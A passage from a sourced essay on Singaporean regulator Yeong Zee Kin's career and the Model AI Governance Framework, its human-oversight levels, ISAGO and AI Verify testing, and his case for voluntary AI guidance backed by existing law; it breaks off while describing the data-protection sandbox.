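# Yeong Zee Kin and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework

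## Yeong Zee Kin's career and the institutions he worked in

Yeong Zee Kin is a Singaporean lawyer and former regulator who led the work on the Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework), a voluntary guide to good practice for companies that use artificial intelligence. Singapore released it in January 2019 and revised it in January 2020. Since April 2023 Yeong has been chief executive of the Singapore Academy of Law (SAL), a statutory body that trains lawyers, promotes law reform and runs the legal research service LawNet.

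Yeong's importance to AI governance comes mostly from the Model Framework. By 2019 there were already many ethical principles for AI. In his *Keynote Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin* (2019), given in Nanjing that May, he said that his colleagues had surveyed the efforts of governments, think tanks and international organisations and found a common core. They wanted to add a way for businesses to act on it. Singapore did this without passing an AI law, relying on the laws it already had.

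### From prosecutor to regulator

Yeong studied law at the National University of Singapore and earned a master's degree in computer and communications law at Queen Mary University of London in 2000. He had spent most of his career in government legal service, according to the Singapore Academy of Law (SAL) announcement of his appointment (2023). He started as a prosecutor and state counsel in the Attorney-General's Chambers, the government's legal office. From 2003 to 2005 the Chambers lent him to SAL, where he ran LawNet. He also spent a few years in private practice and became a partner in the technology and intellectual property group of the law firm Rajah & Tann.

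He then worked at the Supreme Court as both senior assistant registrar and chief information officer. According to the speaker's note for *Year In Review*, his keynote for the Centre for AI and Data Governance at Singapore Management University (SMU), he managed the court's lists of shipping, intellectual property, information technology and employment cases. He also developed its procedures for electronic discovery, the exchange of digital documents between the sides in a lawsuit. He later returned to the Attorney-General's Chambers as director of technology law. During that time, he advised the Cyber Security Agency and the Smart Nation Programme Office, which ran the government's digitisation drive.

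His official biographies do not give dates for most of these posts or for his move to the regulator. He had moved by 2017, when OpenGov Asia (2017) interviewed him as deputy commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission.

### Two jobs in one building

Until March 2023, Yeong held two posts at once. He was an assistant chief executive of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and at the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which operates as part of IMDA, he was deputy commissioner. IMDA develops Singapore's digital economy by promoting new technology among businesses and increasing the supply of skilled workers, and it regulates telecommunications and media. The PDPC began work in January 2013 to enforce the Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA).

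The PDPA is Singapore's binding law on how private organisations collect, use and disclose personal data. An organisation generally needs a person's consent, with some exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Singapore* (Yeong, 2019) describes several other duties: an organisation must correct wrong data on request (section 22), protect data with reasonable security arrangements (section 24), stop keeping it once there is no legal or business purpose for it (section 25), and send it abroad only to recipients that offer comparable protection (section 26). The Act applies to a company that trains or runs an AI system on personal data, although it was not written with AI in mind.

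The two posts had conflicting aims, at least on paper. The SMU Centre for AI and Data Governance described Yeong's role at IMDA as that of a "champion" of AI and data analytics, responsible for getting companies to adopt them, finding the talent, and developing the governance to go with them. At the PDPC he managed data protection policy and the issuing of enforcement directions against organisations. The same official was therefore encouraging companies to use AI and enforcing the rules on the data they put into it. That could make a regulator lenient, but it also meant that the people who drafted the AI guidance knew very well what the data law already required.

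A biographical note from the Singapore Academy of Law, written while Yeong was still at IMDA, credits him with overseeing the "development" of the PDPA as well as the amendments proposed in 2020. DealStreetAsia's later biography, *Yeong Zee Kin*, credits him only with the review and amendment of the Act between 2018 and 2020. The narrower account is safer, since the Act dates from 2012 and he held court and government-lawyer posts between his early career and his time at the regulator.

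### The 2018 discussion paper

The Model Framework grew out of a discussion paper, an advisory council and a university research programme. S. Iswaran, Singapore's minister for communications and information, announced all three on 5 June 2018, and IMDA described them in a fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics Initiatives* (2018).

The PDPC, Singapore's data protection regulator, took up AI ethics because it reasoned that AI in a services economy like Singapore's would probably be built into systems that process personal data. In its *Discussion Paper on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Personal Data* (2018), which set out this reasoning, it called for governance that was technology-neutral and "light-touch", because rules made too early might distort how the technology developed.

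The PDPC instead proposed an accountability-based approach. An organisation assesses its own risks, takes measures that suit them, and keeps enough records to show a regulator or an affected customer how it reached its decisions. The PDPC based this approach on two principles. Decisions that AI makes or assists should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should be human-centric, which for the PDPC meant designing them around the individual customer and avoiding foreseeable harm.

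A company would then work through four stages, in which it would settle its objectives, choose internal governance measures, plan how to deal with customers, and decide how much of each decision to leave to the machine. For the last stage, the PDPC offered a matrix of the probability and severity of harm. If both are high, a company may want a person to make the final decision, with the system only suggesting options. If both are low, as with a cleaning robot, the company can let the machine plan its own route around the no-go zones that people have set.

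The PDPC left companies a lot of room to decide for themselves. Organisations could adopt all or part of the framework. A company that cannot explain how its system works, as may happen with neural networks, should at least be able to verify that the system performs as expected. A company that keeps a person in charge of the final decision may conclude that it need not tell customers much about its internal processes. The PDPC did not try to settle who pays when an AI system causes harm, although it noted that good records would help as evidence in a dispute.

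Of the 22 contributors it thanked for feedback, 13 are public bodies or government teams, including the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, which IMDA called an early and active collaborator. The other nine include Amazon Web Services, Facebook, Microsoft, Cisco and a software industry lobby. The list includes the state's Competition and Consumer Commission but no consumer association. A consultation like this tends to produce guidance that companies find workable, but it is weak evidence of what people subject to AI decisions would have asked for.

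### The Advisory Council and the research programme

The Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data was meant to bring in outside views. The minister appointed it, with former attorney-general V.K. Rajah as chairman. The minister announced the full membership on 30 August 2018, according to OpenGov Asia, and the council first met on 30 November.

*Inaugural Meeting of Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI* (IMDA, 2018) names the council's eleven members, and Yeong was not one of them. Eight came from business: one each from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, the Singapore bank DBS, Temasek International (part of the state-owned investment group), a venture capital firm and two smaller companies. The other three were the diplomat and academic Chan Heng Chee; Peter Ho, who chaired the steering committee of the National Supercomputing Centre; and Rajah. IMDA described the group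 as including advocates of social and consumer interests, but none of the posts it listed was at a consumer organisation.

The council was only advisory and had no power to make rules, investigate companies or impose penalties. According to IMDA, its tasks were to talk to companies' ethics boards, investors and consumer advocates, to set up panels of legal, technical and international experts, and to help the government write standards and codes "for the voluntary adoption by the industry". Yeong's slides show that it could also point to issues that might need legislation. At its first meeting, it discussed the PDPC's paper, suggested improvements and asked for wider consultation on the draft.

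The third project, a five-year programme on the governance of AI and data use, went to SMU's law school, which won S$4.5 million from the National Research Foundation and IMDA in a competition open to all the country's institutes of higher learning (SMU, 2018). On 24 September, SMU opened a Centre for AI and Data Governance to carry out the programme (SMU, 2018). According to Yeong, the programme's executive committee included both funders, SMU and the national programme AI Singapore, so the research was done in close contact with the agencies whose policy it would inform.

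In his Nanjing speech, Yeong said Singapore was not planning a general AI law, but he expected laws for particular sectors to need changes as AI reached them. He wanted the programme to work through the legal questions beforehand, such as who is responsible when a self-driving vehicle hits a stationary bus. His slides also described a roundtable of sector regulators and public agencies, which was meant to agree common principles and coordinate any sectoral rules that proved necessary.

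### Davos, a prize and the OECD

Iswaran announced the Model Framework on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. IMDA's release, *Singapore releases Asia's first Model AI Governance Framework* (2019), explained that the PDPC's earlier paper had listed areas for organisations to consider, while the Model Framework recommended measures they could implement. Singapore released the document for public consultation and pilot use, and signed an agreement with the Forum to work on its adoption. The second edition followed in January 2020, along with the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations (ISAGO), a questionnaire for checking a company's practice against the Model Framework. IMDA's *AI Governance Initiatives* (2020) states that more than 60 organisations contributed to ISAGO.

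Yeong's biographies from the Singapore Academy of Law and DealStreetAsia, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Yeong Zee Kin*, all say he "spearheaded" the Model Framework's development. Their wording is so similar that they should count as one source, which probably originated with his own office. Still, the claim fits the posts he held, which covered both AI governance at IMDA and policy at the PDPC, and he was the official who explained the project abroad. It is reasonable to say that he led the work, though he was not its sole author.

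In 2019 the PDPC and IMDA won a prize from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a United Nations forum. The ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that co-organises the forum, lists the winning project as Singapore's "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance and Ethics Initiatives". The entry covered the Model Framework, the Advisory Council and the research programme together, as IMDA explained in *Singapore wins international award for its Artificial Intelligence governance and ethics initiatives* (2019), so the same biographies slightly overstate when they say that the Model Framework won. Online voters picked five finalists in the category, and an expert panel chose the winner. Yeong collected the prize in Geneva on 9 April. The Model Framework was then eleven weeks old and still in its proposed form, so the judges can have had little evidence of whether it changed what companies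 did.

Yeong's part in the OECD's work is less clear. In 2018 a committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, formed an expert group called AIGO to help prepare a set of AI principles. The group developed a common understanding of what an AI system is and described the stages of its life cycle. According to the OECD, this work contributed to the OECD AI Principles, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. Yeong's biographies call him a member of AIGO, but the OECD's list of participants does not include him and names a different IMDA official, Xinrong Yang, for Singapore. He may have taken part alongside her or attended some of the meetings. The group had more than fifty members, from governments, companies, unions and universities, so it is hard to judge any one person's influence on the outcome.

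According to his biographies, he was also part of the OECD's later, separate network of AI experts, ONE AI, which first met in early 2020 (OECD, *Guidelines for ONE AI members*, 2024). He was an observer at the European Commission's expert group on AI, which finished its work in June 2020.

### The Singapore Academy of Law

Yeong left IMDA and the PDPC to join SAL on 1 April 2023. Denise Wong took over both of his former posts, as her TechLaw.Fest biography shows, and later became the PDPC's commissioner.

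SAL is a self-funded body that Parliament created by an Act of 1988, and it does not regulate AI. The chief justice is its president. Yeong told Asian Legal Business that SAL's work is divided into professional development, the development of Singapore law, and trust services. A serving Supreme Court judge heads its law reform committee of 14 practitioners, government lawyers, judicial officers and academics. In his 2026 presentation *Law Reform in Practice*, Yeong counted more than 70 reports from this committee and said that Parliament had adopted the recommendations of about 40 per cent of them.

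SAL works on AI through that committee, which has published three papers on copyright and generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), drawing on roundtables it held in 2025. At the end of June 2026 it responded to a government consultation on a law for autonomous vehicles, which the government plans to bring to Parliament in 2027. The proposed law concerns the question about the bus that Yeong raised in Nanjing seven years earlier. SAL can only make recommendations, and the government and Parliament will decide.

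### Who did what, and when

Because Singapore's AI guidance kept growing after Yeong left, it is easy to credit him with too much of it.

Work that his biographies say he led:

- January 2019: the first edition of the Model Framework, with the second in January 2020.
- 2018 to 2020: the review and amendment of the PDPA.

Work that his agencies did while he was there:

- June 2018: the discussion paper, the Advisory Council and the research programme.
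- January 2020: ISAGO, which IMDA and the PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum.
- May 2022: the pilot of AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit for AI systems.

Work that came after he left:

- June 2023: the AI Verify Foundation, through which IMDA and technology companies develop the toolkit, and a discussion paper on generative AI. Both feature in IMDA's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023).
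- February 2024: the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, from the association of Southeast Asian states.
- March 2024: the PDPC's advisory guidelines on using personal data in AI systems that make recommendations and decisions.
- May 2024: the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, a separate document that the OECD describes as an expansion of the 2020 edition.

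## What the Model Framework asks of companies and how AI Verify tests it

The Model Framework keeps the two principles of the 2018 discussion paper, that decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric. In the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the PDPC conceded that no company can be perfectly explainable, transparent or fair, and asked companies to get as close as they can. It took "human-centric" to mean that people's interests, including their well-being and safety, come first when a company designs or uses AI.

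The guidance is for companies that deploy AI at scale, whether they built the system or bought it. It is not for a firm whose ordinary software package gains some AI in an update. The PDPC also left out legal liability, intellectual property and the effects of AI on jobs and competition, which it thought needed separate study. The advice covers internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with the people affected.

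In his Nanjing speech, Yeong compared two decisions that a travel insurer might automate: whether to approve an application for a policy, and how to assess a claim from a policyholder injured on holiday. He used them only to illustrate human involvement, but the insurer would have to work through all four areas for both decisions, and would usually reach different conclusions for each.

### Internal governance

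The PDPC advises companies to manage AI through the structures they already have. A company's risk management system can cover AI risks, and an ethics review board can consider ethical questions. Particular people or departments should be responsible for assessing harm to individuals, for choosing and maintaining the models, and for reviewing how the company deals with customers. Staff who work directly with a model may need training to interpret its output and notice bias. A salesperson who only uses an AI product should at least know its limits and when to call an expert.

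Mastercard, one of the PDPC's example companies, gives each proposed AI project a risk score, based partly on the data involved and the effect on individuals. High-risk projects go to a council that includes the chief data, privacy and information security officers, while low-risk projects go straight to development.

A travel insurer that copied Mastercard's approach would probably let its underwriting department run the application model under ordinary controls. The claims model would go to the council, because a mistake could leave an injured person unable to pay a hospital bill. The claims model would also need an owner in the claims department with the authority to withdraw it.

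### How much to leave to the machine

The PDPC describes three arrangements:

- Human in the loop: the system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts. A doctor may use AI to suggest diagnoses but makes the final one. HSBC works this way with loans, according to the PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases*: a model scores each application, and staff weigh the score along with the applicant's debts and credit history.
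- Human over the loop: the system runs by itself while a person supervises and can take control if something unexpected happens. The PDPC's example is a satellite navigation system whose driver can change the route.
- Human out of the loop: the system decides and no one can override it. The ride-hailing company Grab assigns drivers this way, since it makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute and a poor match rarely endangers anyone.

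To choose the level of human involvement, a company places the decision on the 2018 paper's grid of severity and probability of harm. The PDPC worked through only one example, an online shop that recommends food. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer can ignore it, so the shop can leave the human out of the loop. The grid is much less useful for harm that is grave but rare, and the PDPC left companies to judge those cases themselves. It did suggest other factors to consider, such as whether the harm is physical, whether the company can reverse it, and whether a person could realistically keep up with the system.

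Yeong thought that letting a machine approve travel insurance applications by itself was "probably harmless" in such a competitive market. He did not explain why, but a traveller whom one insurer turns down can usually buy from another the same day. He thought letting a machine decide the injury claim by itself was probably unsuitable. The claimant cannot take the claim to another insurer and may already owe money for treatment. Even if the model is seldom wrong, a wrong decision would do enough harm to call for a person in the loop, or at least over the loop.

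The two decisions are more closely connected than they appear in the example. If the application model approves an applicant whose heart condition the policy excludes, the harm comes only when that person falls ill abroad and makes a claim. An insurer that assessed only the approval would underestimate the harm.

### Data, models and records

The PDPC's guidance on operations management starts with data. A company should know where its data came from and what has happened to it since, check that it is accurate and up to date, and look for bias. One common kind is selection bias, where the training data do not represent the people the system will be used on. The PDPC's example is a face recognition system trained only on Asian faces and then used on a mixed population. The PDPC also recommends using separate data for training, testing and validating a model, and testing the model on different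 demographic groups.

The advice on models comes in two tiers, because the PDPC accepted that doing everything for every algorithm would cost too much. The measures it considers basic are explainability, robustness (coping with faulty or unexpected input) and regular tuning. If a company cannot explain a model, it can at least check repeatability, meaning that the model gives the same result in the same situation. Three other measures are more expensive, and a company may keep them for the features that matter most:

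- traceability, a record of how the model was built and what it decided
- reproducibility, which means that an independent team can get the same results
- auditability, which means that the system is ready for an outside assessment.

For the application model, the insurer could reasonably stop at the basic measures. It would test what happens when a customer types a birth date in the wrong format, and retune the model as travel patterns change. The claims model needs more than these measures. If the insurer trained it on past claims mostly from young travellers, it may assess the longer hospital stays of older ones incorrectly. The insurer would also want a log of the data and model version behind each assessment, so it could reconstruct a disputed case months later.

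A claimant might still not learn much from that log. The PDPC recognises that publishing the details of a fraud detection system would help fraudsters, and the models insurers use to assess claims often look for fraud. The PDPC suggests explaining decisions by comparison instead, for example by telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. An insurer could similarly tell a claimant which missing document would have changed the result.

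### Communication with the people affected

The PDPC encourages companies to tell customers that they use AI, to explain how it affects decisions about them, and to write in plain language. It also says companies should have a policy on what they explain and when. As a guide, it suggests that companies disclose as much about an AI decision as they would about a human one. This keeps companies from explaining less when they use AI, but it does not much help customers of companies that never explained their decisions.

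Companies may also let customers opt out of AI, depending on the risk, the cost and whether another way of deciding exists. If they do not, the PDPC thinks it prudent to offer some other recourse, such as a review. It calls human review "reasonable" when a fully automatic decision has a material effect on a consumer.

On the application page, a contact address and a sentence saying that an automated system checks applications would probably be enough. The injured claimant should get reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and a review of the case by a person. The review matters most because only it can get a wrongly refused claimant paid.

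### What the 2020 edition changed

Most of the 2020 changes were additions. The PDPC put company examples into every area, explained the supervisor's role in the human-over-the-loop arrangement, and added robustness, reproducibility and auditability. It renamed "customer relationship management" as "stakeholder interaction and communication" to include regulators, business partners and employees. It also clarified that audits of an algorithm's inner workings are for when a regulator requests them as part of an investigation.

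The wording became softer too. The first edition of the PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, published in January 2019, said companies "should" disclose whether they use AI and "should" have a policy on explanations, while the 2020 edition said they "are encouraged to" do both. The 2019 edition told companies to ensure that a person could take control of safety-critical systems, which the 2020 edition said "would be prudent". The 2020 edition also cut a passage from the food shop example that said the shop should consider correcting a system that keeps promoting sugary drinks. Both editions were voluntary, so the changes had no legal effect, but they left customers with less to quote if they wanted to hold a company to the text.

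The 2019 edition gave processing a bank loan as an example of a decision with less impact on the individual than medical diagnosis. In 2020 the PDPC replaced the loan with a product recommendation, which is a much clearer example of a minor decision.

### ISAGO and the Compendium

ISAGO turns the four areas, along with a short section on why the company wants to use AI, into questions. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), the published guide, includes questions on whether the company has assessed the probability or severity of harm to those its system affects, whether it chose a suitable level of human involvement based on that assessment, and whether it tested the model on different demographic groups.

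The guide lists practices to consider beside its questions. For human involvement, one such practice is to set a confidence threshold and have staff review any result that falls below it. The guide warns companies not to attempt every practice, and labels some questions as relevant only in limited scenarios. A company therefore decides which questions apply to it and answers them itself. This can help a firm find its own gaps, but it gives an outsider little reason to trust the answers.

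The Compendium of Use Cases shows what companies did in practice. Its first volume came out in January 2020 and its second later that year. The PDPC's *Volume 2* includes a case very close to Yeong's example. At Sompo Holdings Asia, the regional arm of a Japanese insurer, staff read every claim by hand. The company worked with AI Singapore, the national AI programme, on a model to flag suspicious personal accident claims.

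They trained and tested the model on more than 2,000 real claims from 2018, using details such as the payment amount and the location of the accident. When the engineers went through its errors with Sompo's staff, they found that some of the original labels were wrong and sent them back for correction. After these and other revisions, the model's accuracy in detecting fraud rose by 12%.

Sompo chose to keep a human over the loop. The system sends valid low-risk claims straight to payment and high-risk ones to a team of investigators, who decide. Between 10% and 20% of customers got their money within minutes. On this description, only a person can reject a claim, which removes most of the danger that Yeong saw in automatic claims assessment. The remaining risk is delay for honest claimants whom the model wrongly flags, and the PDPC gives no figure for them. The Compendium consists of success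 stories from willing companies, so it is good evidence that the advice is workable but not of how often companies follow it.

### Guides for workers and professionals

Two other publications extended the Model Framework to people's jobs and skills. *A Guide to Job Redesign in the Age of AI* (PDPC, 2020) splits a job into tasks and sorts them into those AI should automate, those it should help with, and those that should stay with people. According to the PDPC's preface, the Advisory Council had asked the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, for ideas on bringing AI into the workplace. The centre produced the guide with IMDA and the PDPC. Yeong's documented connection to the guide is that he held senior posts at both agencies.

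The Singapore Computer Society, a professional body, published the AI Ethics and Governance Body of Knowledge in October 2020 with IMDA's support. It is a reference work for professionals, based on the Model Framework. The government wanted trained people who could help companies apply the guidance and assess one another's work, according to *Singapore's model framework balances innovation and trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

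Yeong co-chaired the Singapore Computer Society's committee on AI ethics and governance, according to the society's *AI Ethics & Governance Steering Committee*. The society released version 2.0 of its Book of Knowledge on 22 August 2024, according to Privacy World's *Singapore Strengthens Her Commitment to Responsible AI* (2024). It has 101 chapters, and ASEAN TechSec's *Singapore Computer Society Releases Updated AI and Governance Book of Knowledge* lists Yeong, by then head of the Singapore Academy of Law, as a contributor.

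### How AI Verify works

With ISAGO, a company describes what it does, and AI Verify adds measurements of the AI system itself. In his 2022 slides, *Singapore's Approach to Building Trustworthy AI*, Yeong presented AI Verify as an early version that companies could try, and said more than 40 had expressed interest in the pilot.

The software runs technical tests for three principles. For explainability, it shows which factors contribute to the model's output. For robustness, it checks whether the model still performs as expected when given unexpected input. For fairness, it compares the model's output with the correct answers to see whether attributes such as sex or age lead to biased results.

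The rest consists of process checks, for which the company records documentary evidence. These cover the same three principles and five more: transparency, repeatability and reproducibility, safety, accountability, and human agency and oversight. For accountability, the company has to show how its management oversees the system. For safety, it has to assess the risks and judge which remaining ones are acceptable, though documents can prove only that the assessment took place, not that it was done well.

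The company then produces a report for a chosen reader, such as its own management, a business partner, a regulator or a customer. In 2022 the company did all of this itself. Yeong presented this as an answer to worries about commercial secrets, and added that IMDA was working towards independent testing. Unless a company uses an outside tester, readers have to trust it to pick representative test data and report all the results.

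### A fairness test with invented numbers

Suppose the travel insurer tests its claims model on 200 old claims, and experienced assessors have already established which were valid. The numbers here are invented.

| | Travellers under 60 | Travellers 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 100 | 100 |
| Valid claims | 80 | 90 |
| Claims the model approves (all valid) | 72 | 72 |
| Valid claims the model refuses | 8 (10%) | 18 (20%) |

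The model approves 72% of claims in each group, so it looks fair on approval rates alone. It would pass the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice, which the recruitment technology company pymetrics uses in one of the PDPC's illustrations. Under that rule, a model that selects 50 of 100 men must select at least 40 of 100 women.

Comparing the model's decisions with the correct answers gives a different result. The model wrongly refuses 18 of the 90 older travellers with valid claims (20%) and 8 of the 80 younger ones (10%), so older travellers with valid claims are twice as likely to be refused.

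A third way of testing might miss the problem. In his 2021 slides on the framework that became AI Verify, *Regulators' Perspectives on AI, Technology and Personal Data Protection*, Yeong described a fair system as one that makes the same decision even if an attribute is changed. A model that never receives the customer's age passes that test automatically, but it could still treat older people worse by relying on something correlated with age, such as the number of medicines a claimant takes.

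### What it means not to set ethical standards

In the 2022 slides, Yeong wrote that AI Verify "does not set ethical standards". In the insurance example, the toolkit can report that the two refusal rates are 10% and 20%, but not whether that gap is acceptable. The company also decides which attributes count as sensitive and which measure of fairness to use. One process check is for evidence that the company had a strategy for choosing the measure and that its list of attributes fits the law and its own values.

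This design makes sense because a fair margin of error in a cancer test is not a fair margin in film recommendations, and a single pass mark for both would be arbitrary. But it also allows a company to complete the tests, publish an accurate report and go on using a model that many people would call unfair. AI Verify can still check a company's claims about its own system. In his slides, Yeong invited the companies in the pilot to help create benchmarks for their industries, which would give readers something to compare a result with.

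### The Foundation and the newer tests

Since June 2023, the AI Verify Foundation has brought in outside developers to build testing tools. The original toolkit was for what Singapore's officials call traditional AI, such as a model that scores a loan or a claim. *Governing AI* (2025), an article in the Singapore public service journal ETHOS, describes a second tool, Project Moonshot, which tests large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Moonshot was then in open beta, and IMDA wanted people without technical training to understand its results. According to the article, AI Verify has 11 principles, compared with eight in Yeong's 2022 table.

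The Foundation also worked with IMDA on the draft of the 2024 framework for generative AI, according to the Data Protection Report's *Singapore releases new guidelines on the use of personal data* (2024). By 2026 IMDA's testing work had extended to AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps with little human involvement. Computer Weekly reported that Lee Wan Sie, who directs IMDA's work on AI governance and safety, described tests of agents with partners in South Korea. An agent is harder to test than the claims model because there may be no list of correct answers to check its work against, and an early mistake can affect every later step.

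### Fitting in with other countries' rules

Companies that operate in several countries do not want a different set of tests in each one. Yeong discussed this problem in about 2020 in an interview with the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS). He expected countries to converge on principles such as fairness and explainability, and thought the OECD's version would probably become the common one. But he expected practice to vary with each society's expectations. For example, how much a company has to explain depends on how a society balances the interests of consumers, business and public policy.

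If he is right, countries can share a vocabulary and a set of tests while they disagree about what counts as a good result. AI Verify suits this approach because it does not set that standard. In October 2023, IMDA and the US standards agency NIST published a joint mapping between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary. A second mapping links AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Each mapping matches the checks in one document to the corresponding parts of the other, so a company can reuse its evidence. But an insurer that has completed AI Verify would still need an audit to be certified under the ISO standard.

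The 2024 ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics follows the Model Framework much more closely. Singapore led its development, according to ETHOS. The Guide is voluntary and has the same four areas, under almost the same names, and the same three levels of human involvement. It lists seven principles instead of two and adds recommendations for governments, which the Model Framework does not address.

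Yeong told KAS that a regional framework was "not inconceivable", and that ASEAN's existing agreement on data governance could be a starting point. He did not expect Asia to copy the European Union, whose harmonised rules serve a single market. The ASEAN Guide came out ten months after he left IMDA, and it lets each member state decide what to require of companies.

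## Yeong's case for voluntary guidance backed by existing law

Yeong made his case for voluntary guidance in speeches and interviews as a regulator, and in articles after he left. He thought that good practice in AI had not yet settled, and that early rules would raise costs and discourage companies. He wanted the law to address outcomes in each sector rather than regulate a technology. He believed that existing law already covered many of the harms, and that voluntary guidance could meanwhile help people work out what conduct was reasonable. Alongside this guidance, the PDPA still bound any company that used personal data.

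### Why guidance came first

In about 2020 Yeong told KAS that industry had not worked with AI long enough for best practices to take root, so governance had to be voluntary and light-touch "for now". A regulator who writes detailed rules before anyone knows what works may push every company into the same mistake. But this is an argument for waiting, and it weakens as companies gain experience. In 2020 the PDPC was already using its Compendium to describe practices it thought other companies could learn from. The argument regains some force whenever a new kind of system arrives, as generative AI did a few years later.

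Yeong argued that regulation makes compliance more expensive, which discourages companies from adopting AI while its uses are still new. In the same interview, he said that trust is key to adoption. A rule that made customers trust AI could therefore increase adoption even as it raised costs. Which effect is larger depends on the rule and the market, and Yeong did not try to measure either.

Yeong had more evidence for his claim about existing law. In 2020 he named product liability, tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), the PDPA and the 2017 rules on driverless vehicle trials, and said he would rather understand how such laws apply to AI before looking at new ones. In his August 2024 article for The Straits Times, *Singapore's twin engine approach to AI regulation*, he added that Singapore's misinformation laws cover doctored images whether a person or an AI system made them.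 The Penal Code also covers sextortion, whether the blackmailer uses a real intimate image or a deepfake.

These examples work because the offence depends on what someone did to the victim, not on the software. A claimant wrongly refused by an opaque model is in a harder position, since it may be impossible to show what went wrong. When KAS's interviewers raised this problem, Yeong answered that practices such as traceability and auditability would help people find the cause of a wrong decision, which would make it possible to apply existing legal principles. But under the Model Framework, each company decides whether to adopt these practices. His reliance on existing law therefore depends partly on companies choosing to keep the records that someone would need to sue them.

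In a speech at SMU in December 2019, Yeong called a voluntary text a "strawman", meaning a first draft that people can criticise, and a step towards establishing "what a reasonable standard of conduct looks like". He expected the discussion to lead to later policy changes. Courts already use reasonableness to decide negligence claims, and the PDPA requires "reasonable" security for personal data. If most companies came to follow the Model Framework, a judge might treat a company that ignored it as careless. Yeong did not make this argument in the speech, but such a ruling is the most direct way for voluntary guidance to gain legal weight without a new Act.

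### One model in a shop and in a car

KAS asked Yeong whether it is easy to tell high-risk AI from low-risk AI. He said it was possible, but that regulation should not focus on the distinction. He gave the example of a model that recognises objects. An online shop can use it to search for merchandise, where a mistake does little harm. The same model in a driverless car has to recognise road signs and people in the car's path.

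Yeong thought the rules for the AI in a driverless car should come from the regulation of driverless vehicles. Those rules would probably cover more than the model, because a car that correctly recognises a pedestrian still has to brake or steer away in time. The regulator would set a standard for detection and response together. He also wanted new technology to meet the same standards as old technology, since the aim of safe roads stays the same.

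The example is a good argument against giving a model a risk level of its own, but a weaker one against a law that classifies uses, since such a law could also treat the shop and the car differently. Yeong encouraged companies to decide whether their system was high or low risk in its context, but he opposed building regulation on that label when a sector's regulator could write a more exact rule. That approach works well for cars, which have a regulator. It is less clear who would deal with problems that cross sectors, such as the opaque algorithms that set prices for consumers, which Yeong called a "brewing problem" in 2024.

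### How his emphasis changed

In Nanjing in May 2019, Yeong said AI laws were unnecessary, except for sector laws, because businesses and the technology both needed space to mature. By November 2022, he was describing other governments as "inching towards regulations", with hard options in the European Union and China. He called Singapore's own guidance "soft regs".

Yeong's 2024 article appeared on 26 August, less than four weeks after the EU's AI Act entered into force. He wrote that Singapore preferred to rely on existing laws and update them where they fell short, and that it was "ready to introduce new laws if necessary". The minister, Josephine Teo, had recently said there were no immediate plans for an overarching AI law, and Yeong did not call for one.

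This was mostly a change of emphasis, since Yeong had always expected some legislation. In 2019 he treated it as something for researchers to prepare for, but in 2024 he could list laws that Singapore had already changed. Several of them made AI easier to build. The Copyright Act 2021, for example, lets developers use copyrighted material for machine learning if they have lawful access to it.

He also wrote that Singapore's approach assumes AI is "merely a tool". If AI is a tool, the law can hold its user responsible, which works very well when someone uses a deepfake for blackmail. But in 2020 Yeong had told KAS that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can learn and make decisions autonomously, and that without set boundaries its decisions might conflict with a society's moral standards. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and he did not try to in the article. An AI agent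 looks more like what he described in 2020. IMDA has since written a separate framework for agents, and in June 2026 Yeong moderated a conference panel on it, according to SuperAI's *Agentic AI in Action*.

Yeong does not oppose binding rules for technology companies in general. Jon Truby's review of *Law and Technology in Singapore* (2026) describes two chapters that Yeong wrote. One explains regulatory sandboxes and proportionate controls on who may enter a market. The other follows the move from broad legal immunity for online platforms towards duties of care, including duties to protect children and handle complaints quickly. Singapore imposed those duties on particular services for particular harms, which is the kind of law he had recommended for AI.

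In July 2026 Yeong told a law reform conference that legal changes had become faster, more interconnected and more specialised, and that law reform "adds greatest value if it moves upstream", meaning that it should help develop ideas before the government consults the public. His example was the Singapore Academy of Law's (SAL) work on copyright. As part of that work, SAL's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception* (2026) recommended changes to an exception that Yeong had praised in 2024 for supporting machine learning. SAL had discussed the subject with people from Microsoft and a software lobby, as well as from publishers, broadcasters and an association of visual artists. The government expected to consult on the Copyright Act in the second half of 2026. The proposal to change an exception less than five years old supports Yeong's warning about legislating early, although this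 early law favoured developers.

### Trying out new uses of data

Yeong's approach to personal data combined guidance with binding law. He told GovInsider in about 2020 that companies training models on large datasets would find it increasingly difficult to get the consent the PDPA requires. He thought that "box-checking" compliance could not keep up. Under his approach, the PDPC would help companies apply the law to new uses and change it where it did not fit.

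Much of this happened in a regulatory sandbox, where companies try new uses of data in consultation with the regulator. The PDPC introduced the sandbox in 2017. When Yeong described it in his SMU speech, it had three stages and had involved close to 30 companies.

1. Engagement. A company explains its commercial aims and the technology to the PDPC. Yeong said that in many cases existing policy turns out to be sufficient, and the company only has to adjust its process.
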